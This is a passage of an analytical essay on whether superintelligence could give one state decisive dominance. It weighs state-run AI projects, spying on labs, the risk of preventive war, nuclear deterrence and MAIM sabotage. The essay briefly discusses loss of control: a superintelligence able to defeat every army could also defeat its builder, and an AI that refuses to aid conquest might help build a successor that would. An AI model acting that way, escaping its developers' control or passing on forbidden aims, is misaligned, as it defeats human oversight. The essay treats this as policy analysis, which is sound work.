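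Kapoor and colleagues' argument supports divided power only if the leader cannot remove its own bottlenecks faster than its rivals remove theirs. They themselves want institutions to reform, and ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient. A government that feared losing a war might waive safety rules, reorganize its armed forces and order agencies to adopt AI, all within months. If only one government did so, slow institutions elsewhere would help it.

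*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), concludes that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because it would also have to perform valuable tasks cost-effectively. Suppose one country's best model can do almost any engineer's job but costs $500 an hour to run, while its rival's can do most of the same work for $5. The rival might gain more economically despite having the worse model.

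High costs are less likely to prevent a decisive military use of AI. A state seeking dominance would probably pay almost anything to run a system that could find all of an opponent's missile submarines.

### How the older arguments have aged

Some of Hanson's forecasts now look wrong. In 2019, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reported that he thought AI was probably at least a century away, which progress in 2025 and 2026 has made look far too slow. In his earlier debate with Yudkowsky, he also spoke in favour of Cyc, a project to build AI from a huge database of facts. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debate's predictions, lists Yudkowsky's scepticism about Cyc among the easier predictions to judge.

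Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to think that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Large language models have come much closer to that than he expected. But they learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which fits his other claim that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know.

He has been largely right about copying. Differences in design matter much less than Yudkowsky predicted, because a developer can train one language model on text that another has written.

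Drexler's picture has held up less well. According to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, his report led readers to imagine that companies would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. The report neglected foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many uses. Shah's expectation that unified systems would win therefore looks better, although competing companies still offer foundation models as services.

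The high cost of AI has mixed effects on whether power would stay divided. Segal reports that private investment in AI in the United States exceeded 109 billion dollars in 2024. Spending on this scale makes it much less plausible that a small, unnoticed team could suddenly take over the world. It also reduces the number of serious contenders, which leaves fewer strong followers to form a coalition. Segal warns that if costs stay this high and AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the middle powers might never catch up.

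### Would diffusion keep pace?

People who expect one project to dominate reply that past technologies spread at human speed, and that rival inventors worked at human speed too. Engineers changed jobs, companies took apart each other's products, and governments had years to respond. Amadori and colleagues describe the expectation that once AI does most AI research, any gap between projects can only grow, and at an accelerating rate.

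If AI progress speeds up, the same amount of leakage that kept earlier competitors nearly equal could leave followers far behind. If followers always need two months to copy an advance, the leader will be about 1.1 times as capable as they are when capability doubles every year, but about 400 times as capable when it doubles every week.

But copying might speed up too, since followers would have their own AI systems to do it. Negotiating an alliance would probably speed up much less, because heads of government would still have to decide whom to trust and persuade their own countries to go along. Faster research is therefore a bigger problem for the argument about a balancing coalition than for Hanson's argument about copying.

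## The case for a state-run project

If AI research sped up so much that other countries had no time to form a coalition, every great power would have a strong reason to want to lead. Advocates of a state-run project want the United States to take the lead by pooling its top AI companies, researchers and chips under government direction. They argue that superintelligence would give whoever has it a decisive military advantage, that China will try to get it, and that private companies cannot keep it from China's spies.

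Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in 2024 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Project*, he presents his main claim as a forecast that the US government will take charge whether or not anyone likes it, because it would not leave superintelligence to a startup, just as it would not have let Uber improvise the atomic bomb. But he also recommends a government project, calling it the only sane option.

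### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In *Situational Awareness*, he uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate the advantage a lead would then give. The American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

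He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast. At ten times the normal pace of progress, a lead of two or three years would equal the coalition's lead of 20 or 30 years.

This calculation is almost the same as Kokotajlo's and has the same weakness. The speed-up also shrinks the lead, unless the leader makes most of its discoveries itself and keeps them secret. Aschenbrenner's military argument therefore depends heavily on his argument about spies.

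The Gulf War is also a poor model for world domination. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a country ahead in AI research would still have to do both. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though Aschenbrenner believes superintelligence could find and disable those too. And after defeating Iraq's army, the coalition did not govern the country but left Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years.

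### Keeping secrets from spies

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that American companies were well ahead of Chinese ones, but that China could catch up by building more data centres and power stations than the United States and stealing the algorithms. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. China might also steal the weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. With a stolen copy of an automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might even finish first by taking less care.

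He doubts that any private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence. A government could vet and monitor the researchers, move them into secure facilities and guard the data centres.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI spent a year studying how such a project might work and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former intelligence officers and special forces operators. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has access to them. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. One researcher described a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all its work.

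Harris and Harris add that American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, but Chinese agencies can try to. A breakthrough at a private American lab could therefore reach China's armed forces before it reached the Pentagon. They argue that until the labs are secure, the United States has no real lead, and faster American progress could help China as much as it helps the United States.

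Outsiders cannot check the report's most serious claims, because many of the interviews are anonymous and the published version has long redactions. The public cases it cites include a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a phishing campaign against OpenAI employees, but no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The claim that China is trying to steal AI secrets is well supported, but it is much less clear whether China has already taken the most valuable ones.

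Government control would not guarantee secrecy either, as the Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project showed. Harris and Harris write that a new project would also inherit foreign supply chains, because American data centres rely on components made in China and most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving those supply chains to the United States would take years, and a project that used existing parts might install Chinese back doors in its own data centres. Even a data centre that no one could break into would be vulnerable to sabotage. Harris and Harris mention an attack that could disable a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months on a budget of $20,000.

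### Why pool the companies?

The government could improve security without a merger by guarding each company separately. The other argument for pooling is scale. By Segal's figures, the United States had five times as much AI computing performance as China. If five American companies divided it equally, each would have only as much as a Chinese project that pooled all of China's. The real division is less even, but the example shows how a country could be far ahead even if none of its companies were.

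Aschenbrenner's other reason is safety. A company that paused for three months to check whether its AI was under control might fall behind a competitor. A single project could pause without falling behind, but only if it had a comfortable lead over China and its leaders were willing to give up some of it. He also objects to leaving so much power with individual chief executives, and has more trust in the constitutional limits on the American government.

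In *The Project* he imagines a joint venture between the government, the AI labs and the big cloud computing companies, rather than literal nationalization. Its relationship with the Pentagon would be like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. Private companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed.

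Aschenbrenner would have other democracies join the project, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain for DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and NATO countries for their industry. The alliance would offer all other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would agree not to build their own.

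Aschenbrenner does not call this a singleton, and he wants different political values to survive. But an alliance that could reliably stop everyone else from building superintelligence would have much of the ability to prevent threats to its supremacy, which is the first power in Bostrom's definition. If it also had the final say on disputes between other countries, it would have some of the second. A more effective ban would bring the world closer to having one decision-maker at the top.

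### Proposals in Washington

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, put the idea first in its annual list of recommendations. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a much higher bar than most definitions set, and is close to superintelligence.

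The recommendation includes two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the money to pay for them. The defence secretary would give AI supplies the "DX" rating, which puts the most urgent defence orders first. The USCC did not propose merging the companies, name an agency to run the programme or set a budget. Despite the reference to the Manhattan Project, these measures would make the government a very large customer without putting the research under its command.

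*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposes several parallel "moonshots". One would be a computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, where the armed forces could build quickly and the government would have ready access. The president's AI adviser would oversee it and a general would lead it, an arrangement borrowed from Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines. For six months, a steering committee would report directly to the president. It would be modelled on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists drove early work on radar and the atomic bomb.

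The memo leaves the question of nationalization open. It argues that AGI depends on more than hardware, so the country can try different approaches by running several programmes at once. This protects against backing the wrong idea, but it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan because it divides the chips and researchers that he wants in one place.

Harris and Harris concluded that the Department of Energy would probably have to own a state-run project, because of its experience with supercomputers, infrastructure and nuclear security. But most of the specialists they interviewed, including people in government, thought the government would be bad at running it day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government to high-level supervision and to monitoring security, control of the AI and the chain of command, and would leave the research to the companies.

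Advocates of a state-run project emphasize oversight because a small group could otherwise take over the project and its technology. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. Overseers would talk directly to the researchers, since some labs now filter what the government hears through their policy teams. Staff would be required to report problems and would be legally protected when they did. If tests showed that an AI was unusually persuasive, nobody would be allowed to use it alone. The project would also need the power to stop development after a security breach or a failure of control.

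These are sensible precautions, but they conflict with the speed and secrecy that are supposed to justify the project. Harris and Harris acknowledge that checks and balances take time, and that the need to prevent leaks keeps the group in charge small. They suggest borrowing from the chain of command for nuclear weapons, in which commanders can make some narrowly defined decisions quickly while other decisions go to the top. But nuclear commanders have only a few choices to make, whereas someone with access to a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything.

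### What China intends

All these proposals assume that China will try to build superintelligence as a national priority. When the USCC published its recommendations, Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter replied that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Aschenbrenner says he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, but he argues that its record makes it too dangerous to assume they are harmless.

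There is some evidence of Chinese ambition in AI. The Special Competitive Studies Project notes that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence openly aim for AGI, and that China's goal is to lead the world in AI by 2030. Harris and Harris cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports, that local officials told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff, and that would-be investors had to go through a provincial Communist Party committee.

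Harris and Harris also treat a Chinese investment of one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence project. They value it at about 275 billion dollars by adjusting for lower prices in China. At the exchange rate they give, it would be worth about 137 billion dollars. Their adjustment is reasonable for Chinese labour and construction, but not for imported chips.

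This is good evidence that the Chinese state considers AI important and wants to protect its best companies. It does not show that China has pooled those companies or decided to race for superintelligence, because a government that mainly wanted economic growth might do the same things. An American national project could also change China's plans. Everyone Harris and Harris asked agreed that such a project would use too much energy to hide, so they expect China to learn of it at once, speed up its own work and try to disrupt the American effort.

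### How far the US government has gone

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and that a government project would be under way by "late 26/27/28". By early December 2026, the United States had several large AI initiatives but no national project that pooled its leading AI resources under one direction.

The government program that most resembles a Manhattan Project for AI on paper is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the program to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to combine its supercomputers, secure cloud computing and federal scientific datasets on one platform. Researchers are to use it to train scientific AI models and build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate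 experiments in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors.

The order pools resources the government already has. The leading AI companies keep control of their chips, models and staff, and take part through partnership agreements that also settle who owns the results. The order also differs in purpose, because it aims to apply AI to science rather than build AGI.

A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than five billion dollars and companies had promised another 2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. About 70 organizations had joined the Genesis Mission's consortium. The mission's director, Darío Gil, described it as a ten-year effort and said "we are limited by funding". The mission is a broad research programme that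 spreads its money across many scientific problems, with 297 projects in the first year according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a task force that coordinates federal policy, although its name suggests something closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind. The name comes from Trump, who has been trying to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explains in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Clayton leads the force, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and are supposed to consult consumers, religious organizations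 and AI companies, among others. A week before the announcement, Trump said that AI executives had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would largely police itself.

Other steps in 2026 brought the companies and the security agencies closer together. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It required the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop a voluntary framework for companies to disclose their models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Under the order, the government asks for a month's access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days,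 according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The most direct attempt to influence the companies' research came in early December. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) says that the NSA asked for a pause and wanted any further work to stay within a small team that coordinated with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December, announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

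That episode fits Aschenbrenner's expectation that alarming capabilities would draw in the security agencies. But the NSA made a request to two competing companies that kept control of their own work. Nobody had merged the labs or moved their researchers to a secure site. A secret project of the size he describes is unlikely if Harris and Harris are right that its energy use would reveal it.

His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it has not failed yet. He also expects the change to come suddenly. He compares it to March 2020, when the United States went within weeks from playing down Covid-19 to shutting down much of the country and spending more than a tenth of its annual output. Slow movement up to December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against him. The forecast is also too vague to test easily, because "some form of" government project could mean anything from a merger of the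 labs to a large set of defence contracts. A fair test would be whether the government can decide what the leading labs build and when they stop, which it could not do in December 2026.

### Keeping options open

A government that takes superintelligence seriously can keep its options open rather than choose between a national project and leaving everything to the companies. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, set out this strategy in 2026 and called it "Freedom of Action".

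This approach is attractive because the main uncertainties may shrink with time. Nobody knows yet whether superintelligence is close, whether anyone could control it, or whether China is racing to build it. Founding a national project to win such a race would commit the United States to one set of answers and might provoke China into racing.

Harris and Harris recommend several measures whether or not there is a state-run project, including better security at existing labs and direct contact between researchers and officials. They also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because it could let the United States choose not to build superintelligence if control looked unlikely. They argue that the United States does not have that option now because it could not tell whether China was holding back too.

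Aschenbrenner would answer that if a government project is inevitable, it had better start a couple of years before the intelligence explosion than in the middle of one, when spies may already have taken the weights. Harris and Harris similarly warn that builders cannot add strong security to a finished data centre and that essential equipment takes years to arrive. A government that wanted the option of a national project would therefore have to start work on secure sites, power and supply chains well before it knew whether it needed them.

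## The case that a bid for dominance would fail or bring war

Preparing early for a national project would also alert China to it sooner. Opponents of racing think China's reaction could make the effort self-defeating, because the more decisive an advantage superintelligence seems to offer, the more a rival would risk to stop another country from being the only one to have it. Even if a country avoided war, it might lose control of its own AI, or its rivals' nuclear weapons might deter it as well as before.

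### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the most systematic version of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and try to show that those assumptions are reasons not to race.

One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that military capability would have to jump suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual rise, and that the AI would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. They also assume that states know all this and act rationally to survive. If China did not know about the advantage, it would not be running a project that the United States had to beat.

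A nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have to act before the American project succeeded, because it could not defend itself afterwards. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even tactical nuclear weapons, gambling that the United States would not answer a limited attack with all-out nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

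They see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival might not have realized what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little reason to race. The leader might hide its progress, but they think, as Harris and Harris do, that rivals would notice a project this large. Or the rival might hold back because it thought it could win, but that would require a very close race, without the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use for safety.

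Better security would not remove the problem. China could keep up if it could steal the research, but blocking theft would give it more reason to attack, and a project that had moved everything to one secure site would be an easier target.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing to build a superintelligence implies a higher risk of losing control of it than advocates of racing admit, though they take no position on how likely that is. An AI that could defeat the armed forces of every great power could also defeat those of the country that built it. And it would probably give a decisive advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it. This part of the argument holds even if no other country attacks. They also warn that the few people in charge of the AI could use it against their own democracy.

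People who favour racing often describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

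These payoffs determine how much trust an agreement would need. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is more than one in nine. An inspection system could therefore be far from perfect and still work. The threshold is low because of the assumption that racing is disastrous. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would have to think the other more likely than not to comply.

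Another of their examples shows why a rational state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese domination as bad as losing control, it will go ahead. An agreement would change its mind only by reducing the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

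### What if one side doubts the assumptions?

The risk of war depends on what the rival believes, whether or not it is right. A rough condition for an attack to make sense is

chance of domination × chance that an attack prevents it × harm of domination > expected harm of attacking

Suppose China's leaders consider American domination as bad as nuclear war, and think an attack on the project would have a 50 per cent chance of working and a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war. On these invented figures, they should attack only if they put the chance of domination above 20 per cent. Leaders who thought it was 5 per cent would do better to spy on the project and try to catch up.

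The Manhattan Trap is therefore weakest when one state believes in superintelligence and its rivals do not. Katzke and Futerman rule this case out by assuming that the United States would race only because China was racing. But a government that wanted dominance for its own sake, or expected China to start later, could race against a rival that had not noticed the danger. It would be risky to count on the rival staying unaware for long, because American advocates have stated their aims in public. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calling on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

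The opposite mistake would be worse for the United States. If China feared a decisive advantage that AI could not provide, the United States would risk war with no chance of gaining that advantage. Patell and Guest (2026) stress in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the perception of a threat could be enough to provoke an attack. They also note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by a private company, as a sign of American state power. China might react the same way to a lead held by companies. But researchers disagree dramatically about how likely a preventive war is, and there is no precedent for one state attacking another over AI.

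*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the assumption that whoever builds AGI first can dominate everyone else. In its example, an AI at capability level 30 might defeat a country whose AI is at level 15, but not one whose AI is at level 29. A leader would therefore need a large lead, which rivals could narrow by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. An intelligence explosion might widen the lead, but it would also make it harder for anyone to stay in control of the AI and use that lead.

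They show the effect of these doubts in a payoff table. It starts as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets nothing. They then cut the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because it might not bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

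But with those numbers, racing is never worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 either way. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. The argument against racing has to rest on two points outside that table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race, and that cooperation has further benefits, such as shared safety research. They also cite a 2025 study that found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or investments that it was pursuing an AGI race.

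### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

A country with nuclear weapons can be much weaker than its opponent and still be too dangerous to conquer. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, made this point in an interview with 80,000 Hours. The United States has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's and far stronger conventional forces, but it cannot force Russia to give up anything Russia considers vital. The outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on strength than on which side cares more and will take the greater risk.

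*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a simple formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile:

smallest prize worth attacking for = (cost of attacking + chance of failure × damage from retaliation) ÷ chance of success

Suppose a state would lose 10 units by attacking and another 1,000 from retaliation if the attack failed. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the prize would have to be worth more than 1,020 units to justify attacking. At 90 per cent the threshold falls to about 122, and at 99 per cent to about 20. By raising the chance of success, AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before a strike was certain to succeed.

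The paper contrasts this with a race to AGI, in which waiting offers no protection because the winner would dominate the loser completely. Whether the winner would have such dominance is disputed. If the loser could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, it could safely wait and would have much less reason to start a war.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, distinguishes subnuclear dominance from a strategic monopoly. A state with subnuclear dominance would be superior in every form of conflict below the nuclear level, such as cyber or drone warfare, but its rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly would have complete power to shape the world's future. Their later post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, accepts that a monopoly probably requires undermining mutual assured destruction, which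 it calls "a high bar".

Subnuclear dominance would still be an enormous advantage, particularly over most countries, which have no nuclear weapons. But it would not make the leader a singleton, because several governments could still refuse its orders on anything they thought worth a nuclear war. As a Lawfare article argues, the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence survives. But if deterrence looks likely to fail, countries will take great risks to preserve it, and everyone will be in danger whoever is ahead.

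To see how demanding a disarming strike would be, suppose a country has 100 warheads for retaliation. An attacker can neutralize each one with probability 0.99, whether by destroying it, blocking the order to launch it or shooting it down. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that no warhead gets through is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The attacker would therefore have a 63 per cent chance of suffering at least one nuclear explosion. To be 95 per cent confident of suffering none, it would have to neutralize each warhead with a probability of about 0.9995, which means failing a twentieth as often. It could do this in two stages, for example by destroying 99 per cent of the warheads in a first strike and stopping 95 per cent of the rest with missile defences.

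A ruthless leader might be willing to lose a city, which would make the odds much better. If the defence has a 0.99 chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that no more than one gets through is about 74 per cent.

The outcomes would not be independent, because warheads share submarines and communications. One breakthrough might disable many warheads, but a mistake by the attacker might leave many usable. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed nine submarines out of ten could still lose most of its large cities.

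### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast and noisy, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are extremely quiet. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither has detected the other. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, underwater drones and satellites that search for surface wakes. Winter-Levy doubts that this would be enough, since the drones have limited endurance and the defender could jam sensors or play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers. He cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

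The Cold War shows that submarines can become easier to find for a time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. But it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once, along with the rest of the Soviet arsenal.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large AI lead could overcome these difficulties by making military equipment much cheaper. A dense network of radar satellites could search for submarine wakes day or night, in any weather. Other satellites could use light pulses to find submarines down to about 200 metres under clear skies, and underwater drones could then follow them. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for such a radar network in 2028.

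The same satellites could look for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. AI is well suited to searching through huge numbers of images, and even an approximate location would reduce the area an attacker had to bombard. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued in War on the Rocks that there were too few pictures of launchers, compared with ordinary trucks, to train such a system. Winter-Levy thinks states probably have plenty, partly because China drives its launchers through Beijing in parades. He and Lalwani put more weight on cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, faster trucks and netting over roads.

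Missile defence has to stop the missiles that survive the first strike. Hundreds of warheads might arrive within half an hour at 20 times the speed of sound, surrounded by decoys that cost far less than the interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop bombs delivered in other ways, such as by the nuclear-powered torpedo Russia is developing.

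Pimpale answers that AI could make missile defence cheaper than attack. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, until AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts only a tenfold fall in military costs by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would make the interceptor cost as much as the missile, which would favour the attacker only if the attacker was richer.

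His evidence does not quite support a tenfold fall in costs either. At the two rocket companies he examines, production accounts for 31 to 51 per cent of spending, and most of the rest goes on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all the other work for free and production costs stayed the same, total costs would fall by about half to two-thirds. He expects AI to make components cheaper too, and thinks savings on military equipment would be larger because so much of its cost comes from paperwork and security clearances. Still, AI would have to make manufacturing much cheaper as well for total costs to fall nearly tenfold.

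An attacker could also try to stop its opponent from ordering retaliation. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to help, but nuclear command systems have many backups, and some bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system that could trigger retaliation if the national command appeared to have been destroyed.

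No one could test the whole plan in advance. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if the report was right, the president would have to risk losing several cities to act on it, and probing the real targets beforehand might look like the start of an attack.

Fast progress would help an attacker more than any single invention would, because it would leave the defender less time to respond. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that the first American Columbia-class submarine takes about 11 years to build, and that even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that nuclear weapons would give a state without comparable AI some time, but not enough.

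A country whose AI was years ahead could plausibly overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. But it would have to build its satellites, drones and interceptors where the rival could see them, and some of the best countermeasures are quick and simple. A rival only months behind could use its own AI to help design more. Nuclear deterrence would probably survive a modest lead, though no one can say how large a lead would break it.

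Nuclear deterrence could also become more dangerous even if it holds. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states that are less confident they could retaliate are more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Pimpale similarly expects worried states to build more weapons, give themselves less time to decide and rely more on launching at the first warning of an attack.

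### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states could deter one another from seeking a strategic monopoly. A country would expect its rivals to disable any project to build superintelligence, so it would not start one. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Rivals would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

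Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so they must be able to see what the rival is building. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security at AI projects would have to be tight enough to keep out terrorists but loose enough for other great powers to watch and sabotage the work. They think it is unclear whether this arrangement would be stable, and rate the risk of war as high.

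Improving security could be particularly dangerous because it could leave rivals to choose between a missile strike and giving up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even countries at war have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks, and an advanced AI might find and fix weaknesses in its own project faster than spies could exploit them. Rivals might also bomb the wrong data centre, or attack a country because they wrongly thought it was close to superintelligence.

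MAIM would probably not last forever. Sabotage can destroy chips and buildings, but researchers would keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, and eventually a country might not need a data centre large enough for its rivals to see. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore regard MAIM as a way to slow AI down temporarily, which could still be valuable if people used the time well.

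*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these problems. It recommends that states agree in advance on how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities and let one another see what happens inside them. These measures would make accidents less likely and an attack less deadly, but they do not address the possibility that superintelligence will stop requiring large data centres.

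Hendrycks and his colleagues also defend MAIM by arguing that sabotage would be cheaper and more likely to work than trying to win a race. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, whom Patell and Guest quote, reject a strategy that relies on good intentions because "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit they cannot tell whether racing or MAIM carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

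### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could earn some of that trust. Under the strategy they call restraint, it would convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if it could. This is very hard because a country that planned to dominate everyone would make the same promises while it waited.

Spending money to demonstrate good intentions would not help, since an aggressive state would also spend it to prevent an attack. A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it is large enough. If an aggressive state valued domination at 100, a penalty of 20 would not deter it. The penalty would have to be at least 100, and damage to its reputation might matter little to a country that no longer needed anyone else's cooperation. A later government might also have different intentions from the one that made the promise.

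Patell and Guest therefore look for commitments that would be harder to escape. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. It could also build weapons that work only after an enemy has attacked, or AI systems that refuse to help dominate other countries. Each idea has serious problems. An American government with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force, and an AI that refused to help with conquest might still help build a successor that would.

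Less ambitious measures might be enough if the other side was uncertain. Suppose China's leaders thought the United States had a 50 per cent chance of getting a decisive advantage and, if it did, a 50 per cent chance of using it against them. They would see a 25 per cent chance of being dominated, just above the 20 per cent threshold in the earlier example. If diplomacy and stronger congressional control over the use of force lowered the chance of the advantage being used against them to 30 per cent, the chance of being dominated would fall to 15 per cent, and attacking would no longer make sense. Patell and Guest accept that restraint would probably not fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States would succeed and was hostile.

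### A deal that each side could enforce

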